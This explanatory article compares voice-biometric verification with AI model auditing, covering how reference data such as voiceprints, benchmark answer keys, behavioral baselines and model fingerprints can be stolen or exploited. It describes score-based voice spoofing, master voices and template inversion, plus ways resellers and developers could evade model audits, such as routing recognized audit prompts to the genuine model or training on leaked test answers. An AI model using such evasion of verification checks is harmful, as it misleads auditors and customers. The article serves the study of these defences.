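# When reference data kept for AI verification becomes an attack resource

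## What is reference data, and why must a verifier keep it?

A verifier checks a claim against a record. The claim might be that a caller holds a certain bank account, that a company's online service runs a certain AI model, or that a developer's model can solve research mathematics. The verifier can't settle such claims from the new evidence alone. It also needs an older recording of the account holder, notes on how the real model behaves, or a list of problems with their right answers. Reference data is whatever a verifier stores to compare with later evidence.

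Reference data describe what a passing answer looks like, so someone who obtains them may be able to produce one without being the right person or running the right model. Engineers who build fingerprint, face and voice recognition have worked on this problem for more than two decades. People who oversee AI systems now keep reference data with a similar weakness.

### Three checks

According to HSBC's *Voice ID FAQs*, a customer who wants to use their voice instead of a PIN calls an enrollment line and repeats "My voice is my password" until the bank has three good recordings, with a limit of five tries. The bank makes a "voiceprint" from these recordings and stores it. On later calls, the customer says the phrase again, and software compares the live voice with the voiceprint and produces a "confidence score". If the match is close enough, the customer doesn't need the PIN. The caller gets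 two attempts before a human agent takes over.

Many customers reach AI models through resellers, known as relays, and can't see which model answers them. A relay can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for this that uses obscure facts. An auditor asks the genuine model many questions with numerical answers and keeps the ones it answers consistently, even when the answer is wrong. The auditor stores the questions, the answers, a rule for how close two numbers must be to count as equal, and a measurement of how often the genuine model disagrees with its own earlier answers. The auditor then asks the relay the same questions. The relay passes if its answers differ from the stored ones no more often than the genuine model's own inconsistency could explain. In a field test on six platforms, 7 of 28 services failed.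 An overseer who had approved one version of a model could use the same kind of check to see whether that version was still running.

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out a program that tests volunteered AI models on unpublished data, so that no developer can have trained on them (NIST, 2026). The first tasks, listed in NIST's *AITE FAQ*, concern quantum dots, genomics and events in video. NIST stores the test data and scores each model's output on them. The results appear in a public ranking with measures of uncertainty, and there is no pass mark. Answers can be checked more strictly in mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a collection of 338 very hard problems. Epoch AI, a research institute, has made twelve of them public. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is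 correct and nothing otherwise.

### From a voice to a score

*Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) sketches the standard two-phase design for software that compares voices. During enrollment, a neural network converts a recording of the known speaker into an embedding, a list of numbers (often a few hundred). The network has learned to make these lists similar for recordings of one person and dissimilar for recordings of different people. The system stores the embedding as the person's template. During verification, the same network converts the new recording into an embedding, and the system computes a comparison score from the two.

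A common score is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For embeddings a and b, *Enkidu* (2025) gives it as

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a customer's template is (2, 1, 2), using three numbers instead of hundreds. She calls again with a slight cold, and the network produces (2, 2, 1). The products add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and both lists have length 3, so the score is 8/(3 × 3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. When a stranger calls, the network produces (1, −2, 2), which also has length 3. The products add up to 2 − 2 + 4 = 4, so the score is 4/9, or about 0.44.

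Someone has to decide where to draw the line. *Inquesto Score* (2026), a test protocol for voice agents, uses a threshold of 0.68, which would admit the customer here and refuse the stranger. With the threshold at 0.4, the stranger gets in: a false match. At 0.9 the customer herself fails: a false non-match. (The numbers do not carry over from one network to another. *Structured Spectral Compression based Low-Bitrate Secure Speech Communications for Internet of Things* (2026) uses 0.5.)

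In practice, the scores of genuine callers and strangers overlap (Rathgeb and Uhl, *A survey on biometric cryptosystems and cancelable biometrics*), so lowering one error rate generally raises the other. *Enkidu* sets its threshold where the two rates are equal. A bank would rather err toward refusal, since a genuine customer can try again. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government services, require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for biometric checks, recommend a false non-match rate under 5 percent, and forbid voice comparison.

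Older literature calls these errors "false acceptance" and "false rejection". Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming* points out that these terms can mislead, because a false match gets a person rejected if they truthfully say they are not yet in a database.

A false match rate also covers only people who aren't trying to impersonate someone. In 2017 the BBC reporter Dan Simmons enrolled his voice with HSBC, and his non-identical twin got into the account over the phone by imitating him, according to Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system*. A rate measured on random strangers would not have predicted this. NIST is cautious about biometrics in general partly because the false match rate does not account for active impersonation.

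Model audits have the same structure, including the noise. In experiments with four models, Fang and colleagues found that a model matched its own recorded answers on 84 to 93 percent of fresh queries, while other models matched them 44 to 79 percent of the time. The ranges are close together. Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, which changes its output much as a bad phone line changes a voice. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this by calibrating its threshold on many legitimate configurations. With audits of 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a cheaper model answered a tenth of requests, the method detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But close relatives are hard to tell apart here too. In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served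 by its developer, and the method never detected it.

Auditors' reference data varies more than a bank's. The KBF method needs questions and answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), an earlier approach, compares text samples from the genuine model with samples from the service. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) assumes that the auditor has a faithful working copy of the model. If anyone can download the model's weights, that copy is not secret, and the only sensitive part of the reference is the choice of prompts.

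### Why a voice can't be stored like a password

Websites have long faced the problem of stolen reference data, and for passwords they have a good solution, which is to store a hash instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. At login, the site hashes what the user typed and checks that the result is identical to the stored hash.

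A thief who copies the file of hashes can still guess passwords by hashing candidates on his own machines and looking for a match, with no server to lock him out after too many tries. NIST requires two defenses against this offline guessing. The first is a salt, a random value at least 32 bits long that the site mixes into each password before hashing. Users with the same password then get different hashes, so the thief has to attack each account separately. The second is a deliberately slow hash. If one computation takes a tenth of a second, an honest user barely notices, but a billion guesses on one machine take about three years. NIST also recommends hashing once more with a secret key that the site keeps elsewhere, preferably in protected hardware. If a password leaks, the site must make the user change it.

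This scheme doesn't work for voices, because two recordings of one person are never identical and a good hash function turns even a tiny difference in its input into a completely different output. The hashes of (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1) have nothing in common, so a verifier that kept only the hash could not tell the customer with a cold from the stranger. Rounding the numbers before hashing helps only partly, because among hundreds of them some will always lie near a rounding boundary and round differently from one recording to the next.

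*Deep Learning in the Field of Biometric Template Protection* (Rathgeb, Kolberg and colleagues, 2023) explains that a verifier has to decrypt an ordinarily encrypted template before comparing anything with it, so the encryption does not protect the template during the comparison.

Offline guessing is also much easier against a voice than against a decent password. Rathgeb and colleagues translate a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 into about 13 bits of security, the strength of a random four-digit PIN. This may be tolerable on a live system that limits failed attempts, but a thief with a copy of the database can keep guessing without limit. For live systems, NIST allows five consecutive failed biometric attempts before it requires delays, and fifty in all unless the system also has an approved defense against fakes.

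A customer cannot also replace her voice the way she can replace a stolen password. Rathgeb and Uhl describe the compromise of a biometric template as a permanent loss.

AI reference data fall between the password and the voice in how easily they can be replaced and how exactly they can be compared. An auditor whose questions leak can draw up new ones from the same model with modest effort, but replacing FrontierMath would mean commissioning hundreds of problems, each of which typically takes a specialist hours to solve. An exact mathematical answer can still be compared like a password. It is either right or wrong, so a verifier could in principle keep it as a hash. A model's free-form behavior is noisy, like a voice, so the verifier has to score it and apply a threshold.

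### What exposure costs

The most obvious harm is a false pass. In lecture slides on protecting templates, the biometrics researcher Karthik Nandakumar lists two ways an intruder can get one. The intruder can replay stolen data into the system, or use the template to build a fake trait and present that. In AI verification, a relay that recognizes an auditor's questions can send only those to the genuine model, and a developer can train on leaked test answers. A false pass is worse than a check that breaks because the check still reports success.

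Exposing reference data can also reveal what the data encode, even if nobody ever tries to pass verification. Rathgeb and Uhl cite several methods for recovering the original biometric trait from a template, which vendors had long maintained was impossible. Test data can be sensitive too. NIST wants its program to accept data that their owners do not want made public, eventually including operational government data that are unclassified but controlled.

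A third harm is linking records. If a bank and a medical helpline both hold templates of the same voice, someone with both databases can tell that the two records belong to one person, even without knowing anyone's name. This matters a lot for people but much less for models, because auditors often want to recognize one model behind two brand names.

Finally, someone can alter the reference. An intruder who replaces a customer's template with one made from his own voice will pass every later check, and the customer will fail. Keeping the template secret does not prevent this. Under NIST's rules for cryptographic login, the verifier must protect every stored key from modification, but only the keys it shares with the user also need protection from disclosure. A test's answer key must also be protected from modification. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it addressed errors in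 42 percent of the problems, and an answer that someone had changed on purpose would distort a model's score just as a mistaken one does.

### Who might want it

Encrypted disks and access controls work best against an outside thief, the adversary most people picture. An insider already has access, and encryption does not stop an administrator who holds the key, so SPIE's *Biometric template security* is right to treat attacks through administrative loopholes separately from attacks on the infrastructure. Suppliers count as insiders too. When Amazon announced in 2025 that it would end its voice recognition service for call centers, businesses could move their callers' enrolled reference data to another company, Pindrop, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. A caller who enrolled with one firm may therefore have a template at two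 others.

The remaining adversary is the party under test, and here AI oversight differs most from banking. A bank does not let callers browse its voiceprints, but a model's developer may have paid for the test and have access to its contents. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and has the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50. Outsiders must therefore rely on OpenAI not to misuse the questions outside the holdout, though access alone is not evidence of misuse. Even a developer with no such arrangement sees the questions if the tester sends them to a model on the developer's servers.

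In NIST's program, developers instead hand over their models, and the institute runs them on data it keeps. NIST therefore holds both the test data and the developers' models. It treats both as controlled unclassified information, and a thief or a disloyal employee would find them in one place.

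## What can be done with a stolen voice enrollment?

An intruder may be able to get comparison scores, stored embeddings, or, if the bank kept them, enrollment recordings from a voice verification system. Some systems send the scores back to the caller's device. The intruder can play a recording to any system where the speaker is enrolled, but has to turn an embedding back into sound before using it to pass a check. A single score contains very little information, so the intruder needs many.

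### Recordings and the Mercor breach

A thief with HSBC's enrollment recordings could try playing a customer's fixed phrase over the phone. He could also answer an agent's questions using voice cloning software, which generates new speech in the voice of a sample. Any clear recording of the customer might work as the sample, even if it didn't come from the bank. In 2026, a company that held many clear recordings lost data.

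Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. According to Contrary Research, every candidate takes a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent. In March 2026, the hacking group TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. The code stole login credentials from the companies that installed it, including Mercor.

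Mercor has confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM, but not the widely repeated claim that thieves took voice samples from 40,000 people. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the people affected, states that an intruder had access to some of its systems from March 24 to 30 and downloaded data. In the copy on file with the state of Massachusetts, the space for the types of data is blank. In a public update on June 25, Mercor (2026) wrote that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use. Mercor did not give a count or mention voices in the update.

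The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed far more. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reports that the group claimed about four terabytes: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, puts the claim at only "hundreds of gigabytes". Extortionists have reason to exaggerate, but Lapsus$ also posted samples. Nolan reports that these included two videos that appeared to show Mercor's AI talking with contractors. If the videos are genuine, the group had at least some interviews.

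A lawsuit that Lisa Gill filed on April 1 alleges that the breach exposed the personal data of more than 40,000 people, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. The complaint mentions Social Security numbers but not voices. Hausfeld, the law firm behind an April 21 complaint, alleges in *Mercor Data Breach* that Mercor held recorded AI interviews and facial biometric data. By April 23 there were at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Mercor denies the allegations and calls them speculative, as teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports.

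The claim about voices comes from *4TB of voice samples were just stolen from 40,000 AI contractors* (2026), a blog post by ORAVYS, a company that sells deepfake detection. ORAVYS attributes the headcount to an index that Lapsus$ leaked. But the figures are inconsistent. According to the group's own breakdown, more than a quarter of the four terabytes was code and databases. ORAVYS also reports two to five minutes of speech per contractor, and even five minutes from each of 40,000 people would take up only about one terabyte as mono CD-quality audio. The headline seems to combine the total size of the alleged theft with a count of people.

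The count could still be right. Forty thousand is 0.8 percent of five million, which Mercor could fairly call a very limited subset. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports only that the breach "appears to include" face and voice biometrics. The thieves probably took some interview recordings, but the public record doesn't establish how many.

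The breach involved contractors' data, not a bank's enrollment database, so it isn't evidence of how well banks guard their voiceprints. It matters to a bank because some of the contractors may also be customers who have enrolled their voices. If Lapsus$ really has interviews and passports from the same people, it can also match the voices to names.

Cloning a voice takes about fifteen seconds of speech, according to ORAVYS, which credits the figure to the *Wall Street Journal*. The figure is second-hand and comes from a firm that profits from alarm, and ORAVYS doesn't say whether the clone has to fool a relative or a piece of software. The exact figure hardly matters for Mercor's contractors, because a 20-minute interview is eighty times as long, and even a candidate who talked for a tenth of it would have supplied enough. It matters much more for people whose only public recording is a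 voicemail greeting.

### Stored embeddings

A bank that deletes its customers' recordings still has the voice embeddings made from them, and voice conversion software can help a thief turn those embeddings back into speech. The software takes a recording of anyone speaking and renders the same words in a different voice. Some versions take that voice from an embedding, so a thief could supply a customer's stolen one.

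The attacker has to know which network the template came from, because two networks can produce quite different numbers for the same voice. A customer whose template is (2, 1, 2) in one network might have the template (−1, 2, 2) in another. A bank might therefore hope that keeping its network private makes a stolen file useless.

*Supervised and Unsupervised Alignments for Spoofing Behavioral Biometrics* (Thebaud, Le Lan and Larcher, 2024) tests an attacker who has stolen a set of unencrypted voice embeddings and knows the design of the network that made them, but has never been able to run it. The attacker trains a network of the same design on other people's voices. The paper treats the difference between the two networks as a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles, so two speakers who are close together in the original network are also close together in the attacker's. Software can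 therefore use the overall shape of each set of embeddings to rotate one until it roughly overlaps the other, without knowing whose voice any embedding represents.

The voices came from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube. The researchers gave the attacker and the target separate halves of the speakers. They measured how often the target system accepted the reconstructed speech at the equal-error threshold, where false matches and false non-matches are equally common (2.31 percent for this system), and at a stricter threshold, where the system accepts 1 percent of strangers.

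| How the attacker matched the two networks | Accepted at the equal-error threshold | Accepted at the 1 percent threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No matching at all | 81.52% | 6.09% |
| Rotation found from the stolen set alone | 94.40% | 90.81% |
| Best possible rotation, with access to the target network | 98.00% | 96.72% |

The researchers were surprised that speech built from misread templates (top row) still passed four times in five at the looser threshold. It mostly failed at the stricter one, so a bank that raised its threshold would usually have stopped this careless attacker, but not one who had found the rotation.

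These recordings were excerpts of two seconds or more, and each embedding described one excerpt, so a template made from a short clip was often enough to fool this particular software. That is better evidence on the fifteen-second question than the vendor's figure, though it isn't evidence about fooling a person.

There are reasons to expect the attack to do worse against a real bank. Both networks had the same design and learned from halves of the same collection, while a bank's vendor may use an unusual design and train it on phone calls. The target also accepted any words, unlike HSBC's system with its fixed phrase. The fakes were somewhat blurred too, with an equal error rate of 12.96 percent when the researchers used them to tell the victims apart. The same method did much worse on a system that recognizes people by how they write digits, where 54.64 percent of fakes passed at the equal-error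 threshold and 0.55 percent at the stricter one. Still, a bank would be unwise to rely on keeping its network secret. The attacker's main advantage was being able to read the templates, which template protection schemes try to prevent.

An attacker who steals the network instead of the templates may also be able to reconstruct voices from it. *Introducing Model Inversion Attacks on Automatic Speaker Recognition* (Pizzi, Boenisch and colleagues, 2023) examines a system that sorts recordings among a fixed list of known speakers. The attacker has a full copy of the trained network and the target's label, but no recording or template. Model inversion starts from noise and adjusts it until the network assigns it to the target. With an existing version of the method, the network assigned up to 54.76 percent of the resulting sounds to the right speaker. The paper's new version, which works through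 the audio in overlapping pieces, raised this to 90.48 percent. The figure was 100 percent for reconstructions of only the network's internal voice features, without audio.

These percentages measure something different from Thebaud's. Pizzi and colleagues tested whether the network would recognize sounds reconstructed from its own representation of a speaker, and those sounds did not necessarily resemble speech. The reconstructed features revealed whether the speaker was a man or a woman, but they were on average more than four times as far from the real speaker's features as that speaker's own recordings are from each other. When the researchers fed the results into deepfake software, the output did not convince listeners in an informal test.

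The study also applies to fewer systems than its title suggests, because the speakers were people in the training data, a standard speech collection called TIMIT. The vendor of a typical bank system trains the network on thousands of other people, removes the layer that identifies them, and uses the rest only to compute embeddings. Enrolling a customer later doesn't change the network, so it contains no information about that customer's voice. But if a vendor does train on its customers' voices, the network becomes reference data too, and installing it on every customer's phone gives attackers access to a copy.

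### Comparison scores

A bank could keep the recordings, templates and network secret and still leak information about a template by reporting each caller's similarity score. Suppose the hidden template is (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, and a sample with embedding (1, 0, 0) gets a score of 2/3. That score reveals the template's first number divided by the template's length. Scores for (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) would reveal the other two numbers in the same way. Recovering a real template is much harder, because embeddings have hundreds of entries and an outsider can submit only sound, but each score still narrows down the possible templates.

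Researchers have known for some time that a voice verification system's scores can help an attacker imitate an enrolled speaker, but this used to take many queries. FakeBob, a well-known earlier attack, needed at least 10,000. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced that to 50. The attacker has no recording of the victim, no template and no knowledge of the target network's design or training. He submits 50 sounds, uses their scores to estimate the victim's voice embedding, and makes one attempt. The improvement came mainly from the speech generator, which the researchers trained so that a small change in the estimated embedding produces a matching change in the voice.

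This method was tested on five open-source speaker recognition systems at two thresholds, the equal-error threshold and a stricter one that standard evaluations also use. It was compared with four other ways of turning the same kind of estimate into speech.

| Target system | Accepted, equal-error threshold | Accepted, stricter threshold | Best other method, equal-error threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
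| ReDimNet, small | 91.65% | 59.83% | 15.99% |
| ReDimNet, medium | 85.47% | 44.33% | 11.62% |
| SimAM-ResNet34 | 76.23% | 34.54% | 10.58% |
| SimAM-ResNet100 | 62.23% | 19.86% | 7.99% |
| TitaNet-L | 68.46% | 17.03% | 34.36% |

The 91.65 percent in the paper's abstract is the highest of ten results. At the stricter threshold, four of the five systems rejected the fake more than half the time. Two Chinese-language systems accepted it 71 and 88 percent of the time at the looser threshold, and 4 and 17 percent at the stricter one.

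A second version of the attack, in which the attacker keeps adjusting his voice as new scores come in, overcomes most of this protection. It succeeded against all 100 victims the researchers sampled for each English-language system, at both thresholds. It took about 300 queries on average at the looser threshold and about 800 at the stricter one. Searching directly for a sound wave that scores well also worked every time, but needed 6,300 queries at the looser threshold and 13,600 at the stricter one.

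A real service might not answer that many queries. HSBC's two-attempt limit would rule the attack out, and even the quick attack would use up NIST's limit of fifty failed attempts before its one real try. Such limits work if every query counts as an attempt, but Hwang and colleagues point to cases where it may not. Cloud services return scores so that their business customers can set their own thresholds. Some apps show the user only a yes or no but receive the score in the server's reply. And if the comparison runs on a phone that the attacker controls, he can read the score from its memory without any server counting his attempts.

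The study tested no commercial services, which is a large gap. By early 2025 the major providers had restricted or prohibited academic testing of their voice verification, and the researchers asked for permission but did not get it. They expect the results to carry over because commercial systems use similar networks. That seems plausible for the comparison itself but less clear for a whole product, which may add noise to its scores, monitor for unusual series of queries, or not return scores at all. Withholding the score is easy and helps a great deal, but it does not rule out an attack. Hwang and colleagues cite one that uses only the accept-or-reject decision, though it needs 10,000 queries or more.

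### One voice that matches many people

An attacker can do surprisingly well without any stolen data. Biometrics researchers use the term "wolves" for people whose voices happen to match many others, and "lambs" for people who are unusually easy to match. In *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022) tried to make an artificial wolf. They adjusted an ordinary speech sample so that the software scored it as similar as possible to a large group of speakers, then tested the resulting "master voice" on people outside that group.

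At a threshold that should admit 1 percent of strangers, a master voice matched on average 69 percent of the women enrolled in the target system and 38 percent of the men. The researchers' earlier attempt had matched 20 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men. They attribute the difference between women and men to an accidental bias in the networks. A system that allows several attempts is more vulnerable, because the attacker can aim each new master voice at the people the earlier ones missed.

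The comparison between a false match rate and a four-digit PIN therefore holds only if the attacker guesses at random. Using a master voice is more like knowing that most customers chose 1234. A master voice also makes a stolen database more useful. Without the database, an attacker has to try the voice without knowing which customers it will match, but with it he can check on his own computer and call only as those customers.

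### Do detectors catch the fake?

A common objection to the acceptance rates above is that modern systems also run a spoofing detector, separate software that judges whether speech came from a live person or a machine. The objection is fair, because the rates measure only whether the speaker recognition software matches a fake to the victim, and none of the tests included a detector that could have rejected the call first.

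In a small 2026 test by Hwang and colleagues, a detector flagged speech from their own generator less often than speech from YourTTS, an ordinary text-to-speech system. They rightly warn against reading much into this, because they tested only one detector in one configuration, and its design dates from 2022. They still regard detection as one of the strongest defenses. They explain the result by noting that detectors learn from ordinary synthetic speech, and a generator built to pass speaker recognition may leave different traces. If so, a detector's success on familiar fakes is a poor guide to its success on new ones. They suggest adding the new fakes to the training data, but this would have to be repeated as new generators appear.

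Vendors' claims don't establish how reliably cloned speech can be detected. ORAVYS advertises more than 3,000 "forensic engines" and lists the signs that analysts look for, such as missing breaths, a rhythm that is too even, and an echo that changes partway through, but it gives no error rates. It also checks for a watermark that some commercial generators put in their output. This check is reliable when the watermark is present, but a criminal can choose a generator that doesn't add one.

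Because most calls are genuine, even a good detector can flag many more real customers than fakes. Suppose it catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine callers, and one call in 10,000 is fake. Out of a million calls, 100 are fake, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 real customers. A bank can't lock all those people out, but it can accept the false alarms if flagged callers only have to answer some questions from a human agent. However, an agent who handles a hundred false alarms for each real one will be inclined to approve callers without checking them carefully.

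Detectors of synthetic speech also can't catch a thief who plays back a genuine recording, because nothing in it is synthetic. Catching the playback requires a liveness check, such as asking the caller to repeat a random phrase, which a recording can't do. A fast enough voice clone can pass that check, so a bank needs both the check and the detector. Hwang and colleagues did not try to get past a liveness check, and they say their results are not evidence that the attack would succeed against one.

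NIST bans voice as a biometric even when a system has an approved defense against fakes, though such a defense allows more attempts with other biometrics. The ban doesn't bind private banks. A bank that keeps using voice would be safer treating a match as one sign among several and requiring something a recording can't supply before any money moves.

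## What can be done with the stored behavior of a model?

A behavioral baseline records how one AI model normally behaves, much as a bank's voiceprint records how one customer sounds. It is usually stored as prompts and responses or as statistics of them. An auditor can make one without access to the model's internals by asking the model questions and keeping the answers.

The most common reason to keep a baseline is to detect when a different model has been substituted. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 187 research papers that used one of 17 unofficial resellers of AI models. The researchers tested 24 services from three of these resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On medical exam questions, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent, while the services sold under that name scored about 37 percent. According to the paper,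 a match with some other model supports a charge of substitution but doesn't prove it.

A model can also change without anyone meaning to deceive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of its models' answers for weeks before anyone noticed. At the peak, the faults affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A customer who had kept earlier answers could have compared them with the new ones.

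Finally, a developer may want to prove that the model behind someone else's service is a stolen or unlicensed copy of its own. It can do this by training its model, before release, to give unusual answers to a few secret questions. These questions and answers are called a model fingerprint.

### Comparing two batches of answers

*Model Equality Testing* framed the substitution problem as a two-sample test, which became the usual statistical approach. The auditor sends the same prompts to the genuine model and the service, then tests whether the two batches of answers could have come from the same source. The batches have to be fairly large because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. The main experiments used 25 prompts, each with a snippet of Wikipedia for the model to continue, and collected about ten answers to each.

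The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are. The one that worked best is crude: line up the answers and count the positions where they have the same token (a word or piece of a word). The auditor then computes

difference = (average similarity within the genuine batch) + (average similarity within the service's batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

Suppose the genuine model answers a prompt with "the cat sat down" and "the cat sat still", and the service answers with "a dog sat down" and "a dog ran off". The genuine answers have the same word in three positions, and the service's answers in two. The four pairs that combine a genuine answer with one from the service match in 2, 0, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 0.75. The difference is 3 + 2 − 2 × 0.75 = 3.5.

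To judge whether 3.5 is a large difference, the auditor can shuffle the answers, split them into two new batches, and compute the difference again. If the service runs the genuine model, the batch labels are arbitrary and shuffling should make no systematic change. Here the other two ways of dividing the answers give −1 and −2.5, so the real division has the largest difference. But with only three possible divisions, the real one would come out largest by chance a third of the time. With 250 answers in each batch there are far more divisions, and the auditor can flag the service only when the real division's difference is in the top 5 percent.

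At that size, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent across several kinds of change to a model. These included watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in the text, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it is cheaper to run. The test was much weaker against the mildest form of quantization. It usually detected further training on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were about something else.

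The researchers then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and it flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the flagged services were further from Meta's released model than a different model would have been. Every service run by Together AI passed, and the paper discloses that one of its three authors co-founded that company.

The test also reacts to harmless changes that honest providers make. Fang and colleagues gave genuine models ordinary business instructions, such as acting as a customer support agent, and varied a few settings. Under these conditions, the test raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials.

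### Newer checks

Fang and colleagues' method, which uses obscure facts, has the best detection rates so far. They tested it on 16 commercial models, substituting each model for each of the others. The method detected all 155 substitutions that a cheating reseller would have reason to make and never flagged a genuine model. In the trials with business instructions, it detected 60 of 60 substitutions with no false alarms. A reseller that substitutes only some of the time is harder to catch. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the method reached 95 percent detection once a budget model answered between 15 and 34 percent of requests, depending on the models. When the substitute was of a similar class to the original, the range was 22 to 55 percent.

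A rival method, IRIS, prompts a model for random numbers, because models deviate from randomness in characteristic ways. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports that when a substitute model handles 30 percent of requests, IRIS detects it 85 percent of the time, with false alarms in 1.7 percent of cases. The detection figure covers only pairs of models that a preliminary test had shown to be distinguishable. Fang and colleagues ran the same software and got false alarms on 4 of 16 genuine models. Both teams have their own method to promote, so an independent comparison would be better evidence than either figure.

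To detect drift, Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts where the model gives two possible first words almost exactly the same probability. When a model is set to always pick its most likely word, most prompts get the same answer every time, but the answers to these prompts vary. Even a tiny change to the model tends to make it give the same one of the two words every time. The auditor finds such prompts by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. Five prompts are enough, with 50 recorded answers to each and three new ones at every later check.

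The researchers tested this on small open models they had altered by known amounts. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the method gave the altered one the higher score 90 percent of the time. Checking every hour would cost $2.20 a year at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. The team also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the provider's public changelog confirmed that it had replaced a Mistral model with a larger one. The team found no suitable prompts for about a fifth of the services it searched, so the method doesn't work everywhere.

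### A fingerprint, step by step

Unlike these checks, which all rely on behavior the model already has, a fingerprint relies on behavior its owner has added. *Hey, That's My Model!* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) describes a fingerprinting method called Chain & Hash.

The owner writes ten questions that nobody is likely to ask by accident. They can be strings of random tokens or sensible questions on odd subjects. The owner also fixes a list of 256 stock replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". To choose the reply for each question, the owner hashes the question together with the complete list of questions and uses the last byte of the result, a number from 0 to 255, to pick from the list of replies. Changing a single question therefore changes the replies to all of them.

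Next, the owner trains the model to give these replies and to answer everything else as before. The training includes varied standing instructions, because the model must still give the replies if a thief tells it, for example, to talk like a pirate. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it the ten questions. Two correct replies are enough to claim ownership.

An unrelated model gives the right reply to any one question less than once in a thousand tries. At one in a thousand, it would pass, by getting two or more questions out of ten right, about once in 22,000 tests. A fingerprinted model that answers each question correctly 90 percent of the time passes more than 99.99 percent of tests. In experiments on four open models, the average probability of the correct reply was between 94 and 100 percent. The fingerprint usually survived further training on medical conversations, although the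 owner sometimes had to ask a couple of dozen times.

The hash is meant to prevent forgery by keeping the claimant from choosing the replies. Without it, someone could put ten questions to another company's model, write down its answers, and present the list as a fingerprint. The rule requires only two correct replies, so the relevant chance of a false match is one in 22,000, assuming the claimant settled on the questions before seeing how the model would answer. The chance of guessing all ten replies is at most (1/256)^10, or less than one in 10^24, but that figure overstates the protection.

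A forger can still train their own fingerprint into a copy of the model. Russinovich and colleagues settle such disputes by date. The original developer can show its fingerprint in the forger's copy, but the forger can't show theirs in the version the developer released earlier.

### When the prompts get out

A check that relies on secret prompts is no longer reliable once the checked party can recognize them. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no cryptographic protection in that case. Fingerprints are exposed in normal use, because an owner who proves a claim in public has to show the questions. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore advise owners to assume that a fingerprint is public and useless after a single test.

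Their answer is to use many fingerprints. They trained 24,576 question-and-reply pairs into a model with eight billion parameters without noticeably harming its other abilities, which is enough for about 2,400 tests at ten pairs per test. However, Russinovich and colleagues found that the success rate of these fingerprints fell below 10 percent when the model was given instructions about style. A different training option brought it back to about 90 percent, but the model then followed its instructions less reliably.

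The estimated chance of a false match is also valid only if the expected replies stay secret. Nasery and colleagues choose each reply at random from a few plausible but uncommon ones, three in their main experiments. If all ten of an owner's questions get the expected reply, the chance of a false match is at most about 1 in 7,000 by their formula. But someone who knows the expected replies can train an unrelated model to give them, so a match would no longer show that a model came from the owner's.

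If the fingerprint is exposed, someone else can also use it to claim the model. The hash in Chain & Hash ties the replies to the questions, but it doesn't tie either to an owner. A person claims ownership by presenting the questions, the list of replies and the hash function, so anyone who has stolen these can make the same claim. The owner and the thief would both pass the test on the same model, including its earliest version, so the dispute would depend on who can prove that they had the list first.

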